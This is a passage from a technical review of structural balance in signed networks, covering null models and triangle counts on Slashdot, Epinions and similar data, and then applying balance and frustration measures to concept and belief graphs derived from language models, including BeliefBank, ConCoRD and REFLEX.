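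Shuffling the signs doesn't account for where the positive links are, however. The same study found that two users are more likely to have a positive link if they have many neighbours in common, so positive links appear in more triangles than negative ones do. On Epinions, 85% of links are positive, but the triangle counts imply that 93% of triangle sides are. Using 93% in the formula raises the share of balanced triangles expected by chance from 68% to 82%. The same adjustment raises it from 58% to 79% on Slashdot and from 60% to 64% on Wikipedia. The observed shares are still higher, but on Epinions and Slashdot the adjustment removes more than half of the apparent excess. This rough correction may be too large, because a tendency towards balance could itself raise the share of positive links in triangles. Vaccario and colleagues describe a more careful null model by Feng and colleagues,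 which shuffles signs only among links that belong to the same number of triangles.

### Some people make more enemies than others

Sign shuffling also assumes that everyone has the same tendency to form positive rather than negative links. Hao and Kovács (2023), in *Proper network randomization is key to assessing social balance*, tested this assumption on Slashdot, Epinions, a trust network of Bitcoin traders and a network of members of the US Congress. In all four, a person's number of positive links poorly predicted their number of negative links, and some people had mostly positive links while others had mostly negative ones.

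This matters most for the all-negative triangle. Suppose a fifth of all links on a site are negative, but in a small group of quarrelsome users, 70% of links are negative and 20% of triangles are all-negative. That 20% is far above the 0.2³, or 0.8%, expected from shuffling signs across the whole site, but only because these users quarrel so much. If the group's signs were random and negative 70% of the time, 0.7³, or 34%, of its triangles would be all-negative, so the group has fewer than expected by chance.

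Gallo, Garlaschelli and colleagues (2023), in *Testing structural balance theories in heterogeneous signed networks*, measured how much the choice of null model affects whether a network counts as balanced. Their four null models differ in whether the links stay in place and whether each node keeps, on average, its own numbers of positive and negative links. They applied the models to Pardus, to alliances and conflicts between countries from 1946 to 1997, and to several smaller networks.

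When the random graphs used for comparison moved the links and treated all nodes alike, nearly every kind of triangle appeared more common than chance. That result doesn't measure the effect of signs, because a sparse random graph has hardly any triangles. With the links kept in place and all nodes still treated alike, only the triangle with one negative link was clearly rarer than chance in the social networks, as weak balance predicts. When each node also kept its own ratio of positive links, the all-negative triangle became rarer than chance too, which favoured the original, stricter form of balance. This evidence was strong for Pardus and much weaker for the countries.

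Hao and Kovács independently developed nearly the same null model and found the same reversal in all four of their networks. They also built a perfectly balanced test network of 3,000 nodes, with a density and share of positive links similar to those of real social networks. Comparing it with versions that had shuffled signs failed to reveal its balance, which is a good reason to prefer the stricter null model.

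The stricter model can also lead to an underestimate of real balance. In a network with one large camp and one small one, members of the small camp have many enemies because of the camps, so a null model that preserves their number of enemies already includes part of the pattern. Balance beyond what this model produces is therefore stronger evidence than balance beyond what shuffled signs produce.

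The procedure does not always find balance, and results for biological networks are mixed. In three such networks, Gallo and colleagues found more unbalanced triangles than chance would produce. But the yeast gene network that Aref and Wilson studied was more balanced than chance would produce, with a frustration index well below that of its shuffled versions.

### How many triangles Slashdot has

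Sign shuffling on Slashdot has produced opposite results for two of the four types of triangle. Leskovec and colleagues found that triangles with two or three negative links were rarer than expected by chance, while Hao and Kovács found that both types were more common.

Vaccario and colleagues repeated the two analyses and found that the results differed because the two studies counted triangles differently. If Ann and Bob tag each other as friends, there are two links between them. Leskovec and colleagues counted a triangle once for every combination of such links, so three people who had all tagged one another counted as eight triangles. This gave a total of 1,508,105 triangles. Merging each mutual pair into one link leaves 579,565 and reverses both disputed conclusions. The number of shuffles made no difference, and neither did a small discrepancy in the reported share of positive links.

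The effect may be so large because 90% of Slashdot's mutual links with matching signs are positive, compared with 75% of its one-way links, according to Hao, Platnick and Kovács. Counting mutual links several times therefore gives extra weight to triangles with mostly positive links and makes those with two or three negative links look rare.

High statistical significance did not protect the results from a flaw in the choice of what to count. Leskovec and colleagues calculated that triangles with two negative links were 175 standard deviations below their expected number, and all-negative triangles were 8.7 below. Their formula exaggerates such figures because it treats triangles as separate draws even though many share links. The larger problem is that a standard deviation measures only random variation, so it cannot reveal this flaw. A concept graph can have the same flaw. If a researcher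 asks a language model about some pairs of words in both orders and others in only one, and counts every answer as a link, the pairs asked about twice will dominate the triangle index.

### Beyond triangles

A network with many balanced triangles may still be far from splitting into two camps. In *Computing global structural balance in large-scale signed social networks* (2011), Facchetti and colleagues used a heuristic search to estimate frustration indices, which measure how far a whole network is from such a split. Aref and Wilson later computed exact indices.

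These global values need a baseline, as triangle shares do. Aref and Wilson report a normalised frustration of 0.71 for Wikipedia elections, which suggests a fairly balanced network, but most of this apparent balance comes from users usually voting yes. Putting every user in a single camp violates only the negative links, which are a little over 20% of the total. The best possible division into two camps lowers the share of violated links to 14.5%.

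*Evaluating balance on social networks from their simple cycles* (2016) estimated the share of unbalanced cycles on Slashdot for lengths up to 20, using 20 million sampled subgraphs. The share rose with length, and beyond about ten links it was close to what random signs would give. The paper infers that signs on Slashdot are correlated only when they are at most five links apart.

That result fits a network with only local order, but it doesn't rule out two camps. If 15% of the signs in a perfectly balanced network are flipped at random, the formula for random cycles predicts that 67% of triangles will be balanced, but only 51% of cycles of ten links. Long cycles would then look random even though the camps were still there. The frustration index is better at detecting such camps, provided it is compared with its values for randomised networks.

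Hao and Kovács also looked at squares, and found that every unbalanced kind was rarer than in their stricter null model. The balanced kinds were more common than in the model, except for the all-negative one. They suggest that people copy the opinions of their friends and reverse those of their enemies. Such copying would produce balanced triangles even if nobody cared about consistency. They add that testing the idea would require data on how the networks grew.

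The evidence for balance is weaker at the level of groups. Zhang and colleagues classified the relations between groups in 24 real networks, 18 of them social or political. Using methods that do not assume balance, they found that the most common pattern was for both positive and negative links to be denser inside groups than between them. They suggest this is because people can only quarrel with those they meet. They found such unbalanced groups even in networks whose triangles were mostly balanced.

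International relations are hard to test for balance because both the links and their signs depend on definitions. Most pairs of countries have neither an alliance nor a conflict, and a brief military clash is a different kind of hostility from a rivalry that lasts for decades. According to Vaccario and colleagues, studies of the international system over time find no steady drift towards balance, and support for balance differs greatly between historical periods. The system is still closer to balance than networks with reshuffled signs. Gallo and colleagues found that two blocs fit the post-war data best when each country kept its own ratio of allies to enemies in the null model, and that a larger number fit best when all countries were alike in the model. Across all the fields they review, Vaccario and colleagues judge the evidence for balance to be strongest for triangles and weakest for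 whole systems.

### Links with a direction

All these results treat links as mutual, but on Epinions or Wikipedia one user rates another, and the direction can change the prediction. Suppose Ann links positively to Bob, Bob links positively to Carol, and Carol then links to Ann. Balance theory predicts that Carol's link will be positive, because Ann is the friend of a friend. Status theory predicts a negative link, because Ann looks up to Bob and Bob looks up to Carol, so Ann has the lowest status of the three. Leskovec and colleagues found that negative links were far more common in this position than expected by chance.

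They extended this to every situation in which a new link completes a triangle. The two people already have a link to or from the same third person, and each of those links has two possible directions and two possible signs, which makes 16 situations. They compared the sign of the new link in each situation with two baselines, how often its sender gives positive links and how often its receiver gets them. On Epinions, status theory correctly predicted the direction of the deviation in 14 situations for the first baseline and 13 for the second. Balance theory was right in 8 and 7, about what chance would give.

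Balance did better where people responded to each other. On Epinions, 97% of replies to a positive link were positive. Only about 70% of replies to a negative link were positive, which is below the site's overall average, although status theory predicts a positive reply. But replies make up only 3% to 5% of the links. The same networks fit weak balance well when treated as undirected graphs, so ignoring the direction of links can make balance look like a better explanation than it is.

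Researchers also disagree about what balance should mean when links have directions. Cartwright and Harary counted every loop, regardless of the direction of its links. Others count only transitive loops, in which one person links to another both directly and through a third. When two people dislike each other, one definition treats their links as a single negative link, as in an undirected graph, while another treats them as positive because the two people agree about the relationship.

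Hao and colleagues compared five definitions of balance on the two Bitcoin trust networks, Epinions, Slashdot and Pardus. Directions and mutual links increase the number of possible signed triangles from 4 to 96. Their strictest null model keeps the links in place and preserves, on average, how many one-way, mutual and conflicting links of each sign each person has. Against this model, the data fitted two of the definitions, the one that ignores direction and the one that requires every transitive loop to be balanced. Against a looser model that preserves only how many positive and negative links each person sends and receives, no definition fitted clearly.

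In this comparison, the data contradicted status theory for most kinds of triangle, the reverse of what Leskovec and colleagues had found. Leskovec and colleagues predicted each new link from the links that existed before it, whereas Hao and colleagues counted patterns in finished networks. Hao and colleagues also extended status theory by assuming that mutual links with the same sign indicate equal status. They warn that testing 96 kinds of triangle at once can produce false positives, though their main results held at several thresholds.

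Balance theory is disputed even for pairs of people. *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed, signed networks* (2024) examined cycles of length two, which are balanced when both people give each other the same sign. As Vaccario and colleagues summarise it, a directed version of balance theory did not consistently explain how often the patterns occurred without a coarser definition of balance.

### Applying this to concept graphs

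A null model for a concept graph should keep the links in place and preserve each concept's ratio of positive links. Words such as "false" or "harmful" may have negative links to many others, as some Slashdot users have many foes. If the null model gives every word the same ratio, all-negative triangles among such words will look surprisingly common, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the AI system's concepts form several mutually opposed groups.

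The rule for assigning signs also affects measured balance. *Structural balance in signed digraphs* (2020) derived signs for the links between employees of the energy company Enron from the text of their emails. With signs based on moral language, 92% of the relations in triangles were balanced, compared with 68% when the signs were based on the sentiment of the same emails. The gap may not reflect much about tension at Enron, because the chance formula gives a similar gap between a network with 97% positive links and one with 85%, even if neither has any tendency towards balance. Concept graphs are vulnerable to the same problem, because a small change in the wording of a prompt could change how readily a language model labels two words as opposites.

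The weak evidence for balance in whole social networks is also a reason not to assume that a model's concepts divide into two camps. Even a high balance score is not necessarily desirable. Vaccario and colleagues reproduce networks of US senators who sponsored bills together in 1979–1981 and 2015–2017. The later Senate is more polarised, and balanced cycles are more dominant there because its members agree with their own party and oppose the other. A concept graph could likewise score well because a model sorts everything into good and bad and ignores finer distinctions.

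A social network can be unbalanced without containing a contradiction, even though people tend towards balance. If two of Ann's friends dislike each other, the triangle is unbalanced, but all three statements about who likes whom can be true. As Diaz-Diaz and colleagues point out, studies have often confused the tension that people feel with the mathematical property of a network. Easing the tension can even reduce balance, since someone who hates conflict may end a quarrel that was part of a balanced triangle. Synonyms, antonyms and truth values are different, because there the meaning of the signs can make an unbalanced cycle impossible to satisfy. When a language model describes relations among people or countries, more balance could even mean less accuracy. If the model assumed that any two countries with a common enemy were allies, its graph would be well balanced but wrong about every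 such pair that wasn't allied.

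## Graphs of related and opposed concepts

An unbalanced cycle in a graph of concepts can reveal a mistake if the signs are defined appropriately. Researchers have built signed graphs of words for about ten years, mainly to improve lists of synonyms. No published study appears to have calculated a triangle index or a frustration index for concept relations drawn from a language model. Predictions about what either index would show therefore rest partly on inference from the mathematics and from experiments on related problems.

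### From thesauri to language models

Early signed word graphs corrected a weakness of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the contexts it appears in. "Great" and "awful" appear in nearly the same sentences, so their embeddings are close together, as if they were synonyms. In *Semantic Word Clusters Using Signed Normalized Graph Cuts*, Sedoc, Gallier and colleagues (2016) tried to separate such pairs. They linked words according to how close their embeddings were, gave negative weights to antonym pairs from a thesaurus, and divided the graph into clusters with a spectral method.

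K-means, a standard method that used only the embeddings, first sorted the words into 750 clusters. Depending on the embedding, between 220 and 286 antonym pairs from Microsoft Word's thesaurus had both words in the same cluster. A well-tuned spectral method removed about 90% of these pairs even without a thesaurus. With antonym links added, fewer than five clusters contained antonyms, according to a thesaurus the method had not used.

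The method separates antonyms, but it does not measure balance. It penalizes every link between two clusters, including negative links, which weak balance requires to be between clusters. The signs also came from dictionaries written by people, so any contradiction in the graph would be theirs. Sedoc and colleagues point out that thesauri give rare senses the same weight as common ones, such as by listing "rich" as a synonym of "absurd".

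The signs might instead be read from a language model with a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared synonym pairs with antonym pairs in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. A probe recovered antonymy almost perfectly from Llama, and synonymy less well. This worked much better than measuring how close two words are inside the model, which barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms in most layers.

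Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, got much worse results from probes of three language models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their probe had to choose among six relations and "unrelated" for nouns not seen in training. They scored it from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score of a probe trained on random numbers. The best result for synonyms was 0.12. For antonyms, the best language model reached 0.15, slightly below the 0.16 of an older method that ignores context. They also swapped the two words in each pair, which should not affect whether they are synonyms or antonyms. The share of synonym pairs the probe classified correctly in both orders was within 0.02 of the random control for all three models.

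The two results are hard to compare, because Cao and colleagues set a demanding test and nouns have few antonyms (their data had 137 pairs of senses). But a signed link has no direction, so a method whose answer depends on the order of the two concepts is a poor source of signs. A probe also tests how a model arranges its internal vectors, which may not match the answers it gives.

In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) grouped 110,000 Turkish terms into 13,000 clusters and had Gemini 2.5 Flash label pairs within each cluster as synonyms, antonyms or co-hyponyms, which are members of the same category, like "cat" and "dog". This produced about 827,000 labelled pairs for $65, and they took 16,000 more from a dictionary. They then trained a classifier on the labels and used it to build a graph of 15 million terms and 520 million synonym links.

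That final graph contains no negative links, because Tosun and colleagues discarded every pair that the classifier did not label as synonymous. It is therefore balanced, even if many of its links are wrong. The 843,000 labelled pairs are more interesting because they are already close to a signed graph, and computing their frustration index would be an obvious first experiment. A low index would need careful interpretation, because Gemini was given a whole cluster at once and could have matched later labels to earlier ones.

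The review by Vaccario and colleagues also covers networks of concepts. The semantic networks it describes are built from word associations, co-occurrence and grammar, and the belief networks from surveys and texts. None of the examples is built from a language model's answers to questions.

### A link is an equation

To see what a balance test would check in such a graph, it helps to read Zaslavsky's form of the balance theorem as a set of equations, one for each link. With x(i) = +1 or −1 for the side that concept i is on, a link with sign s(i, j) requires

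x(i) · x(j) = s(i, j).

The graph is balanced exactly when all the equations have a common solution. Multiplying the three equations of a triangle shows why an unbalanced one has none:

s(i, j) · s(j, k) · s(k, i) = x(i)² · x(j)² · x(k)² = 1.

Each x appears twice, and the square of +1 or −1 is 1. So if the product of the signs is −1, no choice of sides satisfies all three equations. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

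Not every equation tests something. In a connected graph of 100 concepts, one can pick 99 links that join all the concepts without forming a cycle, and some choice of sides will satisfy those 99 whatever their signs. Each further link closes a cycle and is a real check. With n concepts, m links and c separate pieces, the number of checks is

κ = m − n + c.

If all 4,950 pairs of the 100 concepts are linked, 4,851 of the links are checks, compared with only 21 if the graph is connected but has 120 links.

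Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Scalar-Intensity Language to Structural Polarization with Validated Signed-Network Measures*, therefore use the score 1 − L/κ, which divides the frustration index L by κ instead of by the number of links. Their nodes are Reddit users arguing about Brexit, but the same reasoning applies to concepts. In the graph with 120 links, a frustration index of 10 gives a normalised frustration F of 0.83, which looks fairly balanced. Their score is only 0.52, because 10 violations is a lot for a graph with 21 opportunities for contradiction. Guo and colleagues found that this score allowed fairer comparisons between networks of different size and density.

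The equations assume exactly two sides. This suits words on a single scale, with "hot" and "warm" on one side and "cold" and "cool" on the other. It also suits arguments for and against a proposal, and truth values assigned to statements.

### Red, green and blue

Many concepts do not divide into two opposing groups. The links between red, green and blue are all correctly negative, but a strict balance test rejects this triangle. The test would accept it if a model wrongly labelled "red" and "green" as the same, because the triangle would then have one positive link and two negative ones.

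Weak balance partly fixes this, because it accepts the correct labels. But it also accepts the mistake, because the resulting signs are consistent with putting red and green in one group and blue in another. It detects a problem only if exactly two of the three labels are wrong.

If each label independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the two tests reject the following shares of triangles.

| Correct signs | Balance test rejects | Weak balance test rejects |
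|---|---|---|
| + + + | 13.6% | 13.5% |
| + − − | 13.6% | 9.0% |
| − − − (three exclusive categories) | 86.4% | 0.7% |

About 14% of triangles contain at least one wrong label. Switching to weak balance stops the false alarms, but among exclusive categories it detects only one in twenty of these triangles. A good score on a graph full of exclusive categories is therefore almost no evidence that the labels are right.

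A better solution is to record "opposite" and "exclusive" as different labels. One can then apply the strict test to links labeled "same" or "opposite", and the weak test to all links, since neither opposites nor exclusive categories can be the same thing. The three labels of Tosun and colleagues come close to this division, although some co-hyponyms overlap, such as "singer" and "actor", which can both describe one person.

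Neither test works when positive links only mean "related". For example, "red" and "blue" are each related to "colour" but exclude each other. This triangle has exactly one negative link, so it fails both tests, and so does the triangle formed by any category and two of its mutually exclusive members. Tests of balance should therefore leave out links that mean "is a kind of".

The word "opposite" has several meanings. "Man" is the opposite of "woman" in sex and of "boy" in age, and "woman" and "boy" differ in both. If a model labels all three pairs as opposites, it produces an unbalanced triangle without misunderstanding any of the words. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring word pairs that distinguishes three kinds of antonym: contrasts within one dimension ("hot" and "cold"), reversals of an action ("cork" and "uncork"), and pairs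 of roles that define each other ("buyer" and "seller"). Contrasts and reversals fit the equations well enough, but roles don't, because the same person can be a buyer and a seller at once.

### Words with two meanings

To sanction something can mean to permit it or to penalise it. A model could reasonably label "sanction" as a synonym of both "permit" and "penalise", and label those two as opposites. The triangle formed by these three words fails both tests, although each label is correct for some meaning of "sanction".

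Giving each meaning its own node removes the cycle, because the permitting sense then links only to "permit" and the penalising sense only to "penalise". WordNet, the dictionary database from which Cao and colleagues took their word pairs, already links senses rather than spellings. Tosun and colleagues instead end by assigning each word to a single cluster. Their example is the Turkish "yüz", which means both "face" and "hundred", so at least one of its meanings loses its links.

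Splitting words also makes it easy to cheat, because anyone can remove any contradiction by splitting one node in the cycle and declaring that the word had two meanings. With enough splits, the graph has no cycles left and is therefore balanced. To prevent this, the list of senses should come from a dictionary and be fixed before anyone sees which cycles are unbalanced.

A balance test can at least suggest which words to look up. Suppose a graph links every pair of 100 concepts, and every label is right except at one ambiguous word, where the model uses the wrong meaning for half of the links and so reverses their signs. About half of the triangles at that word will be unbalanced, compared with about 1% at each other word. A word with only a few careless labels will stand out much less.

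Shifts in meaning can also build up over several words. Tosun and colleagues give the chain from "hot" to "spicy" to "pain" to "depression", where each step is plausible but linking "hot" to "depression" is absurd. To prevent this, they let a term join a cluster only if it is a synonym of more than 51% of the cluster's members. Because these shifts can build up along a chain, an unbalanced triangle is better evidence of a contradiction than a long unbalanced cycle.

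### Random errors and reversed concepts

If the true relations are balanced and each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, Aref and Wilson's formula for random signs gives the expected share of unbalanced triangles as

u = (1 − (1 − 2e)³) / 2.

At an error rate of 5%, this is the 13.6% in the table above. Nearly all of these triangles contain exactly one wrong label. Triangles with two wrong labels look balanced, but they make up less than 1% of all triangles.

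The formula also works backwards, as

e = (1 − (1 − 2u)^(1/3)) / 2.

If 5% of a model's triangles are unbalanced, random errors in about 1.7% of the labels would be enough to explain it. This estimate can be made without knowing any correct answers, which is the main attraction of measuring balance. But it assumes the errors are independent, and it can be far off when they are not.

"Inflammable" means "easily set on fire", but it looks as if it should mean the opposite. Suppose a model treats it as a synonym of "fireproof" and labels all its other links to match, so that "combustible" becomes an antonym. The model has switched that node, meaning it has reversed the sign of every link there, and the graph stays balanced. Among 100 concepts with links between all pairs, 99 labels would be wrong and the test would detect none of them. If the same number of errors fell at random, about 5.8%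 of the triangles would be unbalanced.

If a model reverses 50 of the 100 concepts, it mislabels all 2,500 links between the reversed and unreversed concepts. The graph is still balanced, even though more than half of its labels are false.

### Agents that make friends and enemies

The experiments that come closest to testing balance in a language model's answers study relationships between simulated people. An unbalanced triangle of friends and enemies is not a contradiction, so these experiments cannot show whether a model's concepts are consistent. They do show how much the result depends on what the researcher tells the model.

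In *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, Cisneros-Velarde (2024) grouped three copies of the same model (Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B or Mistral). Each agent started with a positive or negative attitude to each of the other two. These six signs have 64 possible starting patterns, and Cisneros-Velarde ran each one ten times. In each of ten rounds, the prompt gave an agent its own and a second agent's attitudes to the third. The prompt also included either the agent's attitude to the second agent ("homophily") or the second agent's attitude to the agent ("influence"), and asked the agent to update its own attitude. Different versions of the prompt called the attitudes relationships, appraisals or opinions.

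A run counted as balanced if each pair of agents had matching attitudes at the end and the triangle was at least weakly balanced. The table gives the share of balanced runs, out of 640 in each setting.

| | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship, homophily | 77% | 6% | refused |
| Relationship, influence | 88% | 26% | 9% |
| Appraisal, homophily | 100% | 44% | 23% |
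| Appraisal, influence | 55% | 0% | 8% |
| Opinion, homophily | 19% | 98% | 11% |
| Opinion, influence | 27% | 56% | 8% |

Five of the 64 starting patterns (8%) are already balanced, so Mistral did no better than its starting point in two settings. The larger Llama often did far better, but replacing the word "appraisal" with "opinion" cut its rate under homophily from 100% to 19% and raised the smaller Llama's from 44% to 98%. A stable tendency towards balance should not depend so heavily on one word. Most of the balanced groups formed by the two Llama models were also entirely friendly, which could reflect a tendency to be agreeable as much as a tendency towards consistency. In groups of ten agents, where all 120 triangles had to be balanced, Llama 3 70B reached balance in 2 of 60 runs.

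*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations with language model agents, argues that prompts like these reveal what the experiment is testing. The September 2026 version of the paper repeats the experiment with Llama 3 70B, the same 64 starting patterns and ten runs of each, but without telling the agents who liked whom. Each agent had a name and a personality, and had to work out the others' relationships from group conversations. The agents described their attitudes in their own words, and the program VADER converted each description to a plus or minus sign according to how positive the language was.

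The share of balanced groups was 34.4%, compared with 60.7% for the original design. Making the agents converse had little effect by itself. The version that added distinct personalities was 14 percentage points below the original, and the version that hid the relationships was 26 points below. The paper concludes that balance "vanishes" when agents have to rely on social inference.

That claim is too strong, because a rate of 34.4% is still more than four times the share of balanced starting patterns. The 60.7% is also an average of Cisneros-Velarde's six rates for Llama 3 70B, which run from 19% to 100%. The rates for both "opinion" settings were already below 34.4%. The conversion to signs is another difference between the designs, and it can easily count a polite description of an enemy as positive. The new design probably did reduce balance, but we can't work out precisely how much from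 these numbers.

The explanation is also uncertain. According to *The PIMMUR Principles*, agents that could see the relationships often invoked Heider's theory in their reasoning, and newer models could identify the experiment's purpose from the prompt. Yet Cisneros-Velarde searched 230,400 explanations by Llama 3 70B and found the phrase "social balance" in only three. "Dissonance", the psychologists' word for the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes, was more common, appearing in up to 14% of responses in one setting. A model can follow a theory without naming it. It can also detect that two facts in the prompt seem inconsistent and change its answer to reconcile them.

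In the new version, an agent with two friends who were enemies typically remarked on the awkwardness and kept both friendships. This is sensible, even though it leaves the triangle of relations unbalanced.

### How to ask a model about its concepts

A researcher who shows a language model its earlier answers, or asks it to label a whole list of word pairs at once, risks the same problem, because the model may adjust its labels to agree with each other. The following procedure is untested as a whole, but it avoids the known faults.

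1. Choose concepts that belong to one dimension, such as temperature or attitudes to a policy. Split ambiguous words into dictionary senses and include a short definition of each sense in the question.

2. Offer four answers: same, opposite, exclusive and unrelated. "Unrelated" means no link. Treating it as a minus sign would repeat the mistake that Cartwright and Harary found in Jordan's experiment.

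3. Ask about each pair in a new conversation, without the model's other answers and without any mention of consistency.

4. Ask about every pair in both orders and in several wordings, and use the same number of questions for each pair so that no pair counts for more than another. For 100 concepts, two orders and five wordings, this comes to 49,500 questions. Some of the wordings should be indirect, for example by asking whether one word could replace the other in a sentence. *The PIMMUR Principles* recommends open questions for the same reason, but somebody then has to turn free text into signs, and should check a sample of the results by hand.

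5. Keep the probabilities. If a model answers "same" in 70% of cases, "opposite" in 10% and "unrelated" in 20%, the link can have a weight of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Guo and colleagues also multiply by one minus the neutral share, which would lower this to 0.48. Their weighted measure followed the results from human labels more closely than their simple count of signs did, although they had trained their labelling model on overlapping data.

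6. Report the triangle index, the frustration index and the number of checks κ, and compare the first two with a null model that preserves each concept's ratio of positive links.

7. Compare the result with the model's own unsteadiness. If two answers to the same question disagree 9.5% of the time, random errors of 5% would explain it, and those errors would leave 13.6% of triangles unbalanced in a graph built from single answers. If 25% are unbalanced in such a graph, random error isn't the whole story, and the failing triangles are worth reading one by one.

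8. Check some labels against a dictionary or human judgments, because repeating the questions will never reveal a reversed concept. This takes less work than one might expect. In a balanced graph of 100 concepts, any 99 links that connect them all determine the signs of the others, so if those 99 are right, every label is right.

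## Belief graphs drawn from language models

Each node in a belief graph is a statement that a language model accepts or rejects, and each link shows how the truth of one statement relates to the truth of another. A concept graph contains only concepts and the links between them, so its nodes are not accepted or rejected. Vaccario and colleagues draw the same distinction in research on human beliefs, where some models represent a belief as the sign of a link and others as the state of a node.

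Researchers have built belief graphs from language models since about 2021, mostly to repair inconsistent answers. They use logical solvers to find contradictions, and no published study appears to have applied a measure of balance to such a graph. Any comparison of the two methods therefore rests on mathematics rather than a direct test.

### BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked the question-answering model Macaw whether each of 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants, such as "a poodle is a dog", was true. They supplied the links between statements themselves, using 1,836 implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and 388 pairs of categories that exclude each other. Macaw accepted nearly all the true statements, but it also accepted many false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", so only about 54% of the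 statements it accepted were true.

A solver then changed the answers that clashed most with the rest. Consistency, the share of applicable rules that the answers obey, rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. A rule applies only if the model accepts its condition. The F1 score, which penalises both accepting false statements and rejecting true ones, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. When the system also gave Macaw relevant earlier answers before each new question, consistency reached 97.0% and F1 reached 86.6.

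*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to supply links. Its system, ConCoRD, passes pairs of answers to a second model, which estimates whether one entails or contradicts the other. In the paper's example, a model names Tbilisi as the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The second model marks the answers as contradictory, and the solver changes the Afghan capital to the first model's next choice, Kabul. On the BeliefBank statements, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%.

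*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) also used a model to generate the statements. Its system, REFLEX, turns each option in a multiple-choice question into a statement and prompts the model for premises that would entail it. It then checks whether the model accepts each premise, and repeats the process for the premises. It also adds the negation of every statement. The graphs averaged more than 350 nodes per question. On three sets of questions, consistency rose from 86–88% to about 96%, but accuracy changed by at most one percentage point (from 79.4% to 79.9%, from 74.0% to 75.0%, and from 80.2% to 80.0%).

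Some of these gains result from how the systems were designed and tested. In BeliefBank and REFLEX, the solver tries to satisfy the same rules that are used to score consistency. BeliefBank's accuracy gain is also inflated, because Kassner and colleagues labelled some statements by hand and derived the other labels from the rules, which makes answers that obey the rules more likely to match the labels. ConCoRD used the same labels, although its solver had to work with estimated links. REFLEX was tested against ordinary answer keys, so its results are the best guide to ordinary questions. Its greater consistency brought almost no gain in accuracy. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) likewise warns that imposing logical constraints does not guarantee that the underlying judgments are correct.

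### How a solver chooses what to change

All three systems treat repair as a weighted maximum satisfiability problem. The input is a list of clauses, each with a penalty. A clause is a set of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. For example, "if a pine is a tree, it is a plant" becomes "a pine is not a tree, or it is a plant". Each of the model's answers is also a clause, and its penalty is the model's confidence in that answer. The solver searches for the truth values that minimise

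cost = total confidence of the answers changed + total weight of the rules broken.

Macaw accepted both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate, which broke a rule that nothing is both. As an invented example, suppose Macaw's confidence was 0.9 that a pine is a tree, 0.8 that it is a plant and 0.6 that it is a vertebrate, and that each rule has a weight of 1.

| Change | Cost of changed answers | Cost of broken rules | Total |
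|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Reject "vertebrate" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Reject "plant" | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Reject "plant" and "tree" | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |

The cheapest option is to reject "vertebrate", which is what BeliefBank did. Rejecting "plant" costs more because it clashes with "tree".

With 350 statements, there are far too many combinations to try one by one. ConCoRD and REFLEX use a solver called RC2, which looks for a small set of clauses that cannot all hold. Because at least one of these clauses must fail, RC2 adds the smallest penalty among them to a running total, relaxes the clauses accordingly, and searches again. When the remaining clauses can all hold, the running total is the lowest possible total penalty.

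The repair with the lowest total penalty may still be wrong. Macaw correctly rejected "a rat is a cat", but the solver changed this answer because rats have tails and catch mice. The mistake probably came from BeliefBank's weak backward rules, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or …". Without these rules, rejecting every statement would satisfy every implication and exclusion. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and attributed about 30% of the errors to a missing rule and another 30% to false beliefs that the solver had failed to correct.

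### Consistency in more recent models

A model can be very accurate on single questions and much less consistent across related ones. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, on 350 question families, each made up of a question and logically related rewordings of it. The models answered 93% to 99% of the original questions correctly but were consistent on 60% to 97% of the families. GPT-5.4-mini without extended reasoning had the lowest consistency, 60%, although it answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly. Its main weakness was contraposition, which turns "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A". It handled 72% of these rewordings consistently, and high reasoning effort raised this to 94%.

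Newer models do better on some formal problems. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested models on logic programs, telling them which of four conventions to use for interpreting "not". Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% under all four. Some open models struggled with programs in which a statement depends on itself through an odd number of negations, a structure that resembles an unbalanced cycle. Two of them got 23 and 25 of 30 such programs right under one convention but only 3 and 2 of the same 30 under another, apparently because their default answers happened to fit the first convention.

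Keeping a whole set of answers consistent is harder, at least for the open-weight models that Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan tested in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026). For each scenario, they asked the model roughly five questions, each on whether the scenario entailed a statement, contradicted it or left it unknown. A solver then checked whether the answers and the scenario could all be true together. The table gives averages over five models.

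| Method | Correct answers | Satisfiable sets |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 77% | 52% |
| Majority of 20 answers per question | 83% | 59% |
| Solver check and repair | 82% | 91% |

In the last method, the solver identifies a conflicting set of answers and the model revises one or more of them. Majority voting was just as accurate, but it left many more contradictions, because it treats each question separately. Salla and colleagues also report that the number of answers that would have to change to restore consistency fell from 2.1 per set to 0.4.

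A set of answers fails if any one of them contradicts the scenario, even when they all agree with one another, so these scores, including the 52%, reflect ordinary mistakes as well as self-contradiction.

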